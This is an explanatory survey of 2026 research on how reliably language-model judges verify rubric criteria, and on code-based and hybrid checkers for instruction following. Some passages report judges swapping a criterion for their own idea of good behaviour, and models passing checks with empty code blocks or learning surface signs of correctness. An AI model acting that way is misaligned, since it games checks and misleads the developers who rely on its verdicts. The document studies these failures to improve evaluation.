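A judge can misapply correct criteria, as happened with the human rubrics on RubricBench. But a wrong choice between two answers doesn't show which criterion the judge misapplied, or whether the rubric left something out. In a cleaner test, the judge gets one correct criterion and one answer, and only has to say whether the answer meets the criterion.

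### Long reports and coding sessions

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 cases, each with an output, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 cases, the output is a "deep research" report, which a model writes after searching for material. These reports average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 cases come from "agentic coding", where a model works on a software project by running commands and editing files. For these, the judge reads the log of the whole session, which averages 49,400 tokens.

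Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the rest. They also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the latest information with no date given. The results therefore apply to clear criteria.

The coding sessions meet 698 of their 843 criteria, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this:

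$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria accepted}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria rejected}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

The judge that always answers "yes" gets 1 for the first fraction and 0 for the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. A judge that accepts 95% of the met criteria and rejects 75% of the unmet ones gets 85%. Peng and colleagues calculate the measure for each of four kinds of criterion and then average the four. These are results for six of the 18 models on research reports, in percent:

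| Kind of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 95.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 91.7 | 49.7 |
| Numbers | 93.8 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 51.3 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 53.4 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 52.2 |
| Average of the four | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 51.6 |

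For coding, the four kinds are the requested result (task), keeping track of progress (planning), correct use of tools, and obedience to system and project rules:

| Kind of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 84.7 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 71.5 | 56.8 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.0 | 62.8 |
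| Tools | 90.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.7 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Rules | 87.3 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 66.8 | 55.2 |
| Average of the four | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges do about as well as people. Measured against the final labels, the two human groups averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding. On coding, one group scored 94.8% and the other 86.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored between them. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from their own work.

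Small judges fall much further behind the best judge on coding than on research reports. Qwen3.5-9B trailed it by less than 7 points on research reports but by almost 18 on coding. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model of the size that developers often fine-tune as a judge, did little better than guessing on research reports.

On research reports, most judges scored highest on format criteria, and several scored lowest on logic. The differences between kinds of coding criteria are less certain because planning and tools have only about 90 criteria each. If about 17% of those are unmet, as in the coding set as a whole, missing one more violation lowers a judge's score for that kind by about 3 points.

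Peng and colleagues read the leading models' incorrect verdicts and found two common mistakes. Some judges accepted partial evidence. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that lacked these but had other information about the study. Others added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a safeguard correctly, because the answer didn't call the safeguard necessary. Judges also replaced a criterion with their own idea of good behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English output where the criterion required Chinese, because the user had written in English.

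Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. A majority vote among the three might therefore correct many errors, but Peng and colleagues only tested repeated votes by the same model. Repeated votes can't fix an error that a judge makes every time, and judges tend to give the same verdict each time. Tkachenko and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

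### One criterion at a time

Checking ten criteria separately on an average coding session means reading about half a million tokens, so developers are tempted to put all ten in one prompt. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy on a sample of its 3,486 single-criterion cases from ordinary chat instructions. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before answering, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with one criterion per prompt and 70.4% with the whole list. Without written reasoning, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%. The labels came from agreement among several language models and matched human labels in 85% of a sample, so the absolute scores are rough. The 12-point difference is more trustworthy because the labels were the same under both procedures.

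On RuVerBench, putting several criteria in one prompt made little consistent difference to judges' accuracy on research reports but lowered it substantially on coding. Peng and colleagues measured a drop of 20 points for Kimi K2.6 and 35 for GLM-5.1 with five coding criteria per prompt. The exact sizes of these drops are doubtful because the experiment used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding criteria. If GLM-5.1 did as well on that fifth as on the full set, a 35-point drop would leave it at 45%, which is worse than guessing. Still, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a prompt held four or five coding criteria.

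The procedure also affects how much the choice of judge matters. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same answers from one model. With all the criteria in one prompt and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 found that the answers met 55% of the criteria and GPT-4o found 80%. With one criterion per prompt and written reasoning, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when the answers and criteria are identical.

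### Rare failures and partial success

Most answers meet most of their requirements, so a careless judge can look accurate. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered each instruction, and people then labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", depending on whether the answer met it. One instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The answer has two grammatical sentences, but it fails the constraint about the letter.

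The labels are 555 "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A judge that always answers "yes" would therefore be right 85.0% of the time, and this makes the accuracy figures much less impressive than they look. Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, separates the judges better. The last row is calculated from the label counts:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts changed by a new prompt layout |
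|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 59.8 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 60.3 | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 63.7 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 61.6 | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 52.9 | 6.3% |
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 30.6 | 0% |

Qwen3.5-4B beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on accuracy but was much worse at telling the labels apart. All the judges were weakest on "partial", and most labelled a partly met constraint "yes" more often than "partial". Peng and colleagues found the same leniency on longer outputs. But there were only 33 "partial" cases, so a few borderline labels could change the macro-F1 ranking.

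The last column shows how verdicts changed when Lee and colleagues reordered the constraints, changed the format of the list, or moved sections of the judging prompt without rewording the constraints. Most judges changed between 3% and 9% of their verdicts. For most judges, about as many changes corrected an error as introduced one, so average accuracy would barely reveal the problem, but someone using the verdicts to decide which parts of an answer need fixing would still notice it.

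Changing the wording can have a larger effect, especially if it changes how strict the judge should be. On the coding part of RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass an output only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. Balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. Presumably the first two had been missing too many violations, and the instruction made Kimi K2.6 too strict. An instruction to accept equivalent wording lowered the score for five of the six judges. A prompt tuned for one judge may therefore not suit another. As a precaution, a developer can ask about each criterion in several wordings. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) does this with six prompts that have the same meaning.

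### Why judges do better on SEQUOR

SEQUOR is a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which a user sets constraints, such as a snarky tone, and the model has to keep following them. Before using a judge to mark the conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested four candidates. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Overall, the judges were right on 91.5% to 94.9% of the answers. Because half of the answers followed their constraint, these figures are also balanced accuracies.

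The SEQUOR test includes answers that a model wrote to break a constraint, and such answers usually break it plainly. The judge is therefore rarely tested on near misses, such as a report that gives three of four required figures, and near misses cause many of the errors on RuVerBench and MCJudgeBench. Each SEQUOR test answer also responds to a single question with a single constraint.

The constraints were also easier, because Canaverde and colleagues had already removed subjective ones. They had three judges mark sample answers and kept a constraint only if all three agreed in at least 70% of cases. The same three judges were among the four candidates in the later test, so the test left out many of the constraints on which they disagreed, along with the errors they would have made on those.

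The judges erred in the opposite direction from those on MCJudgeBench, wrongly rejecting answers more often than they missed violations. GPT-OSS-120B, which Canaverde and colleagues chose for the benchmark, recognised 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers that were supposed to follow the constraint. Models wrote these answers and people checked only a subset, so some of the 11.7% it rejected may have broken the constraint.

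### Turning verdicts into a score

SEQUOR counts a turn as successful only if the answer meets every constraint in force, so the judge's errors compound. If GPT-OSS-120B accepts an answer that meets a single constraint 88.3% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes an answer that meets three constraints only 0.883³ = 69% of the time. Models score much lower on SEQUOR with three constraints than with one, and the judge's errors may explain part of that difference.

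Let $v_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that an answer meets criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. Three common ways to combine the verdicts are

$$S_{\text{all}} = \prod_k v_k \qquad S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k v_k \qquad S_{\text{limit}} = \Big(\prod_{k \in H} v_k\Big) \sum_k w_k v_k$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The first rule requires an answer to meet every criterion. The second gives credit for each criterion met. The third does the same, except that an answer scores zero if it fails any hard limit in the set $H$.

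Suppose a landlord asks for a notice about a water shutoff, and two answers get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct date and time | 0.50 | yes | no |
| Has at most 100 words | 0.20 | no | yes |
| Includes a phone number | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.15 | no | yes |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
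|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria must pass | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| Sum with the weights above | 0.65 | 0.50 | A |
| The same, with the word limit as a hard limit | 0 | 0.50 | B |

With equal weights, a friendly notice with the wrong date beats a correct one. Hard limits prevent this, but they also let one wrong verdict change the score much more. If the judge miscounts the words and passes A on length, A's score under the last rule rises from 0 to 0.85, and A wins. Under the plain weighted sum, the same mistake raises A's score from 0.65 to 0.85 and doesn't change the winner. Hard limits are therefore safest for criteria that a program can check. Calculating the sum outside the judge also stops the judge from changing the weights or adding a tie-breaker, as some judges did on RubricBench.

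In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how much good weights help by keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed and changing only the weights. A model compares each pair of criteria in both orders and picks the one that is more important for the instruction. Each comparison sets a target ratio between the two weights, which is 1 if the model's answers disagree or it calls the two equal. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which gives larger weights to criteria that win more comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them after reading its earlier reasons.

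On six benchmarks, Yang and colleagues' method raised accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over weighting the criteria equally. The largest gain, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on RewardBench 2's precise instructions. Asking the model for a number for each criterion changed accuracy by less than a point either way. Yang and colleagues chose two settings separately for each benchmark, which may make their method look slightly better than it is.

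On RubricBench's human rubrics, the new weights raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 79.5%. Weights mattered far more in Sun and colleagues' experiment with a bank of general criteria, where equal weights lowered performance by 18 points. The weights probably had less to correct on RubricBench because its human rubrics are short and contain mostly essential requirements.

### What the judge needs to see

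A judge can't check an answer against material it doesn't have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the retrieved passages didn't include the cost. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge found that one of them gave a price per square foot.

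The three authors work for a company, Hosho, and share their prompts and detailed results only on request. However, the datasets are public, and the authors report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance.

In the most direct comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims, half of them supported by a source document. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% when they saw only the claim, and 77.5% to 79.5% when they also saw the document. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but Gemini with the document was far more accurate than Opus without it.

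Giving a judge more material can make it less accurate. For news summaries, Gemini scored 76.9% with the original article, but only 61.8% when it also had a correct summary written by a person. It seems to have marked true sentences as errors because the human summary left them out. When a question had only one right answer, adding that answer to the source raised accuracy by about 5 points. A reference answer is therefore risky unless every good answer must agree with it.

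Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its answers using the judge's comments. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, had written 1,080 answers to IFEval prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, commented on each answer, the model that wrote it revised it once, and IFEval's program checked the result. One version of the judge read only the answer, and another also read the instruction. For comparison, the models also revised their answers without comments and, separately, with a list of the failures the program had found.

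| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge without the instruction | 70% |
| None, only told to revise | 87% |
| Judge with the instruction | 88% |
| List of failures from the program | 90% |

Feedback from the judge without the instruction made the answers worse. They met 84% of their constraints before the revision, and the feedback led the models to fix 90 violations and introduce 331 new ones. In 185 of the 331, the judge had flagged a constraint that the answer already met. The other 146 were side effects of changes made for other reasons. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

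Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge, but many judges can't see the system prompt, where a company often puts its own rules about format and length. Kumar and colleagues imitated this in a follow-up on 300 of the answers by removing such constraints from the request shown to the judge. When the answers were revised using the judge's feedback, the share of constraints they met fell by 8.0 points, and two repeats gave almost the same result. Revising the same answers without feedback had raised that share by 5.9 points.

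Access to the instruction prevented the harm, but it didn't make the feedback very useful. On those 300 answers, Gemini with the full instruction complained about roughly half of the constraints that the answers already met. This is much worse than recent judges do on RuVerBench, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and here it had to report faults rather than answer yes or no about one criterion. When the prompt asked whether the answer met every constraint, instead of whether it was good, false complaints fell from 55% to 41% of the met constraints, but the revised answers were no better.

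## Checking counts and formats with code

Kumar and colleagues got the best revisions when the feedback came from IFEval's program. Counting is trivial for such a program but hard for a language model because of how the model processes text.

### Why models miscount

Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A word like "bookkeeper" may become two or three numbers, which don't show how many times the letter "e" occurs. The model can count the letter only if it has learned how each token is spelled.

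Words are easier to count than letters, because tokens usually show where a new word begins. But the model still has to keep a running total across the whole text, and it does limited calculation for each token. If it states a total straight away, the number is usually an estimate. It can count more accurately by writing out the words and numbering them, but this is slow for a long answer, and the model may skip or change a word as it copies.

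*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) shows how much judges' word counts can differ. In this benchmark, models write analogies as paragraphs with blanks to fill in, then grade one another's work. One criterion is "impressive length". When five judges graded the same paragraph with their reasoning and tools switched off, they reported word counts from 79 to 120. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated about 120 words, considered the paragraph comparable in length to the reference paragraphs, and gave it 6 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 79, considered it noticeably shorter than the references, and gave it 4.

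Nordfors doesn't give the true count but prints the paragraph with its blanks filled in for one topic. That version has 88 words. Three of the blanks contain two-word phrases, so the original probably has about 85. Gemini was much closer than Claude on this paragraph, but it counted 108 words in one of the reference paragraphs, which has 120.

Current models do better when they can reason first. The leading judges on RuVerBench scored above 90% on criteria about formats and numbers, although a criterion about numbers may be about a figure in a report rather than the report's length.

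There is more evidence on how well models follow such constraints when they write. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting 98.4% of constraints when it had one to follow. With seven at once, it met all of them less than half the time. Grok 4.1 never produced an answer with the exact number of characters requested, even when that was the only constraint. Writing to an exact length is harder than checking the length because the writer has to plan ahead, so these results are only indirect evidence about judges.

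### What a code check does

Suppose an instruction asks for a product description of under ten words. To check this with code, a developer or a model first turns the requirement into a function:

```python
def under_ten_words(answer):
    n = len(answer.split())
    return n < 10, n
```

The function splits the answer at spaces and line breaks, counts the pieces, and returns the verdict and the count. When a program runs the function on "A well-known, low-cost, easy-to-use tool that works", the result is `(True, 7)`, so the answer passes.

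But the requirement doesn't define "word." If the developer replaces `answer.split()` with `re.split(r"[\s-]+", answer)`, the function also splits at hyphens. The same answer now has 11 words and fails. Each function correctly applies a reasonable definition. Common word processors count a hyphenated compound as one word, so a user who checks the length in one would accept the answer.

The version that splits at hyphens also has a bug. If the answer ends with a line break, the function counts an empty word after it and returns 12. A description of exactly nine words would then fail. The bug is easy to miss because the function works on any test answer that doesn't end with a line break.

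The person or model judge reading the result needs to distinguish an answer that failed the check from a function that crashed, because a crash isn't evidence about the answer.

### Checks that people write in advance

In the most controlled approach, a person writes a function for each type of constraint before any model answers. IFEval, IFBench and Vasileva's benchmark all work this way. Vasileva's benchmark has 36 types of constraint and ran 369,753 checks on the 15 models' answers.

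Someone who writes the instructions and the functions together can settle definitions in advance. Vasileva's instruction for an exact word count defines a word as anything between spaces, with "state-of-the-art" as an example of one word, and the function uses the same definition.

The functions also give partial credit, so a 48-word answer with a target of 50 words scores about 0.96 but still fails. Partial credit can make compliance look much better than it is. On the constraint that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of the answers passed.

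A fixed collection of functions can check only the constraints someone thought of. If a user asks for a packing list in alphabetical order with no item longer than two words, the collection may have no function to check that.

### Checks that a model writes for each instruction

A model can instead write new functions for each instruction, as ARJudge does for its own questions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method called NSVIF. It is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines language models with formal logic.

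Take the instruction "Write a cheerful post about gardening. Either keep it to 100 words or start with a line beginning 'Summary:'." NSVIF has a language model list the constraints and write a formula that connects them:

$$T \land G \land (W \lor S)$$

Here $T$ means that the tone is cheerful, $G$ that the topic is gardening, $W$ that the post has at most 100 words, and $S$ that it starts with the summary line. The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or".

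The model then classifies each constraint as logical or semantic. It writes Python functions to check the logical ones, $W$ and $S$. For each of the semantic ones, $T$ and $G$, it writes a short prompt asking a language model about that constraint alone. If a function crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If they all fail, NSVIF asks a language model about that constraint instead.

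Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results. A cheerful gardening post of 140 words with a summary line fails $W$ but satisfies the formula. A judge that only counted constraints might wrongly mark it down for meeting three out of four. By this stage every constraint is either true or false, so a line of ordinary code could do the same calculation. Using a program matters because Su and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often made mistakes when it worked through the logic itself.

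The NSVIF paper describes a test on VIFBench, its own set of 820 answers to English writing instructions. Of these, 391 follow their instructions and 429 break them. Each instruction has two to ten constraints, including at least one that code can check and at least one about tone or topic.

Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that really follow the instruction) with recall (the share of good answers that the verifier accepts):

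$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

All the methods in this table use GPT-4.1. The last row is calculated from the numbers of good and bad answers:

| Method | F1 | Bad answers accepted (of 429) | Good answers rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| Prompted judge, optimized reasoning prompt | 67.1% | 41 | 173 |
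| Discussion among three roles | 78.9% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without code checks | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |
| Accepting every answer | 64.6% | 429 | 0 |

The prompted judge accepted 81% of the bad answers and scored less than five F1 points above a verifier that accepts everything. Many of the bad answers had the right tone and topic but missed the word count, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the count. Separating the constraints and combining them with Z3 removed most of these errors. Checking the logical constraints with code raised F1 by another 10.8 points.

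Even the best plain judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 of only 76.9%. NSVIF raised this to 83.9%, and it raised the F1 of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Max from about 71% to 93% or more.

Gains on ordinary requests would probably be smaller, because eight of the ten constraint types in VIFBench are ones that code can check.

NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the prompted judge. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but misclassified at least one in 508. For example, it treated topics as logical constraints and checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". The prompted judge accepted nearly everything, however, and was right on only 54.1% of the answers, compared with 60.4% for NSVIF. Still, a small fine-tuned judge may have similar trouble writing its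 own checks.

Su and colleagues traced the 41 errors that NSVIF made with GPT-4.1. In 24 of them, including all 23 cases where NSVIF accepted a bad answer, GPT-4.1 had changed the text of the answer while passing it to the function, so the function checked text that the original model never wrote. This should be easy to prevent by having a program load the saved answer instead of having GPT-4.1 retype it. Another 12 errors were wrong judgments about tone or topic, four came from failed functions, and one came from a constraint that GPT-4.1 had invented.

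The results can also help a model fix its answer. GPT-4.1 had failed nine of the instructions, and Su and colleagues had it revise those answers with NSVIF's explanation of which constraint failed and why. All nine passed within five rounds. When the only feedback was that the answer had failed, three of the nine still failed after 15 rounds.

### Checks learned from labelled answers

Both of these approaches start from the instruction. *AutoPyVerifier* starts from answers that already have labels, and searches for a few functions that reproduce the labels. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, a language model first writes several small sets of functions. The method then repeatedly picks a promising set, shows the model examples that the set wrongly accepts or rejects, and asks for up to three improved versions. It picks the set $V$ with the highest value of

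$$\text{F1}(V) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta\,|V| + \gamma f$$

where $t$ is the number of times the search has already tried to improve this set, and $T$ is the total for all sets. The square root therefore favours sets that the search has neglected. $|V|$ is the number of functions, so larger sets lose points. The last term is a bonus: $f$ is 1 if the set gets more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones right, and 0 otherwise. The settings $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the balance. After 20 rounds, the method returns the set with the best F1, which in these experiments had between one and six functions.

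Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used GPT-4.1's answers to four benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, calls to software functions, and instruction following. They then applied the finished sets to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are the F1 scores on IFBench, the benchmark closest to counts and formats:

| Model writing the functions | First attempt | After the search | On the other model's answers |
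|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

Every model's score rose after the search, but some of the gains don't reflect better checking. GPT-4.1 got 34.7% of the IFBench prompts right. At that rate, if F1 is averaged over the good and bad answers, a set of functions that accepts every answer scores 25.7, and one that rejects every answer scores 39.5. Those are exactly GPT-5.4 mini's scores before and after the search, so its functions almost certainly went from accepting everything to rejecting everything. GPT-5.4's final set scored only slightly higher than one that rejects everything.

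Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is much more convincing because its functions worked nearly as well on the other model's answers. But those answers were to the same instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the functions would work on new instructions. The scores after the search also come from the best run, measured on the same answers that guided the search.

GPT-5.4's small set of functions for predicting whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct reached 80.1 on competition mathematics, and 74.8 on the other model's answers. Functions learned this way mostly check for signs of a good answer, such as a complete structure or agreement between the working and the final result. These signs can help spot bad answers, but a wrong solution can also be complete and consistent. A model trained to pass such checks might learn to produce the signs without getting more answers right.

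The functions always give the same result for the same input, but sometimes a language model first extracts that input from the answer, such as the final answer or a list of steps. An extraction error can then cause a wrong verdict even if the function is correct, much as GPT-4.1's copying errors did in NSVIF.

When GPT-4.1 could run the best learned functions on a draft before answering, its accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Its accuracy on the other three benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 6.6 points. The search had used labelled answers to these benchmarks, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

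### How checking code goes wrong

Most of the errors in Vasileva's benchmark were in finding the right piece of text to check, not in counting. An early version had 30 types of constraint. An audit of about 56,000 failed checks found problems with 5,733 (10.2%).

About two-thirds of these errors involved notes that models added to their answers. A model might write an essay without the letter "j", then fail the check because it added a note saying that it had avoided "j". Formatting caused other errors. Asterisks around bold text led to false failures, as they do on IFEval's strict check, and the full stop after "1" in a numbered list was mistaken for the end of a sentence.

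Some errors were in the tasks themselves. In 106 of 189 logic puzzles, the clues allowed more than one solution, but the function accepted only one.

Vasileva had models put the final answer between a pair of tags to separate it from the notes. This solved the largest problem but created another, because some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the parser took the first tag it found instead of the last. The error affected at least 7,581 scored rows across all types of constraint.

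A later audit of the full benchmark found this error and three others. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck samples of answers that had narrowly failed, and people then confirmed or dismissed the problems it found:

- The function that splits text into sentences also treated tables, bullet lists and JSON as sentences. Between 33% and 59% of the sampled near-misses on sentence order were wrong for this reason.
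- The JSON parser took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one, even when the answer contained several separate objects. This caused 1,051 false failures on the logic puzzles. Fixing it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on them from 15% to 59%.
- The parser for ordered lists couldn't read several common layouts. About 27% of the sampled failures on that constraint were actually correct answers.

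Vasileva fixed the errors in how the code handled tags, sentences and JSON and rescored the answers before the final analysis, but left the list parser as a known limitation. A language model helped find these bugs. A model may be bad at counting 300 words but still detect that a program has counted a table as a sentence.

Writing a function twice from the same specification doesn't reveal errors in the specification, because both versions will repeat them. In the first audit, independently rewritten functions agreed with the originals on 99.98% of the checks that had no known problem, which is good evidence that the functions did what their specifications required.

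Code can also accept answers that it should reject. One constraint asked for a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed, models had written block markers with nothing between them. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. The published specification says the blocks should not be empty, so the function evidently didn't enforce this. If a developer used this check as a training reward, the model would receive the full reward for empty code blocks.

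### Requirements that need a model

Better programming can fix most of these errors, but some requirements have no fixed rule that a program could apply. Vasileva rejected constraints such as keeping a formal tone throughout, introducing a new argument in each paragraph, and being factually accurate. A program can look for slang, repeated phrases or a particular date, but a letter without slang can still be rude, and a writer can repeat an argument in different words. A program can check a fact only if someone supplies the correct value or a reliable source.

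Many requirements combine something a program can check with something it can't. If a user asks for "three practical suggestions," code can count the suggestions, but it can't judge whether each one is practical. For a vague limit such as "keep it short," someone has to decide what length the user meant, perhaps 100 words, before code can check it.

A *hybrid verifier* uses code to check some requirements and a language model to check others. In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such verifiers for 64,900 simulated work tasks. In these tasks, a model works with files and tools while a simulated user gives feedback and sometimes edits the files.

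For each task, a model lists the requirements and gives each one a condition for success, the evidence to look at, a code check or a question for a judge, and a weight. The code checks cover the final files, the state of the workspace and the record of what the model being tested did. The judge assesses the meaning of the work and how that model went about it.

The final score is a weighted sum, capped if the model crosses a "red line". For an expense report task, code could check that the spreadsheet opens and that its total matches the receipts, while a judge assesses whether the summary explains the largest costs. Deleting the original receipts could be a red line.

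The simulated user makes the code harder to write because it may replace a source table halfway through a task. A function that hardcodes the old total would then fail a correct report, so the verifier has to calculate the expected values from the source data and what happened during the task.

Zou and colleagues test each verifier before they use it. It has to accept a correct reference solution and reject deliberate failures, including incomplete work, damaged files and a workspace that the model never touched. Another model runs these tests and looks for places where the task gives away the answer. If it finds a problem, the responsible part of the system tries to fix it, and the system drops the task if problems remain after a set number of rounds. These tests would probably catch a check that accepts empty files, but they can only find the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

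Models trained on the Cowork-Gym tasks improved by an average of 4.1 to 8.7 points across six benchmarks, depending on the model. This suggests that the verifiers are useful for training, though the tasks, the simulated user and the training methods also contributed. In Cowork-Gym, the choice between code and a judge is made while each task is being built, when there is time to test and repair the result, but a judge given a new instruction has to make that choice while judging.

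## Training a judge to decide when to run code

ARJudge learned by imitation when to check with code instead of words, so its training did not account for whether running code led to a better verdict. Other researchers have given judges tools without any training, or trained a judge on the results of its own attempts.

### Tools for judges without training

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added three tools to prompted judges such as GPT-4o. The fact-checker splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, and searches the web for support. The code tool passes the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run extra tests. The maths tool uses the same interpreter with a prompt about checking calculations. Findeis and colleagues added it after early trials suggested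 that the code tool didn't work well on mathematics.

A language model first responds to fixed questions about each of the two answers, such as whether it might benefit from running code. The system then runs every tool that gets a "yes", unless tools look useful for only one answer. In that case, it chooses at random, with even odds, whether to use them. If no tool looks useful, an ordinary judge without tools decides. When tools have run, a language model reads their results alongside the answers and picks the better answer.

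The largest gain was on 310 hard programming problems, each pairing an existing correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. With tools, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 38% to 72%. Without tools, every judge scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they favored the style of GPT-4's code. Much of the gain therefore came from overcoming this bias, which this way of building pairs exposes.

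To test the judge on long factual answers, the researchers took 100 pairs written by GPT-4o mini and put one to three false details into one answer of each pair. With a short prompt asking for the better answer, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a longer prompt that had it write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them. The longer prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement, and it used far fewer resources than checking every claim on the web. Three people labelled the same pairs, and when they named a winner, they chose the intended answer 77% of the time.

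Results in mathematics were mixed. On 483 problems from the RewardMATH benchmark, tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4o with the longer prompt from 87.9% to 92.6%. On 116 school-level problems where the wrong answer in each pair was GPT-4o's own, the judges with tools reached only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the longer prompt and no tools beat them all. A model that has misread a problem will probably misread it again when it writes code to check the answer, and the code will confirm the mistake.

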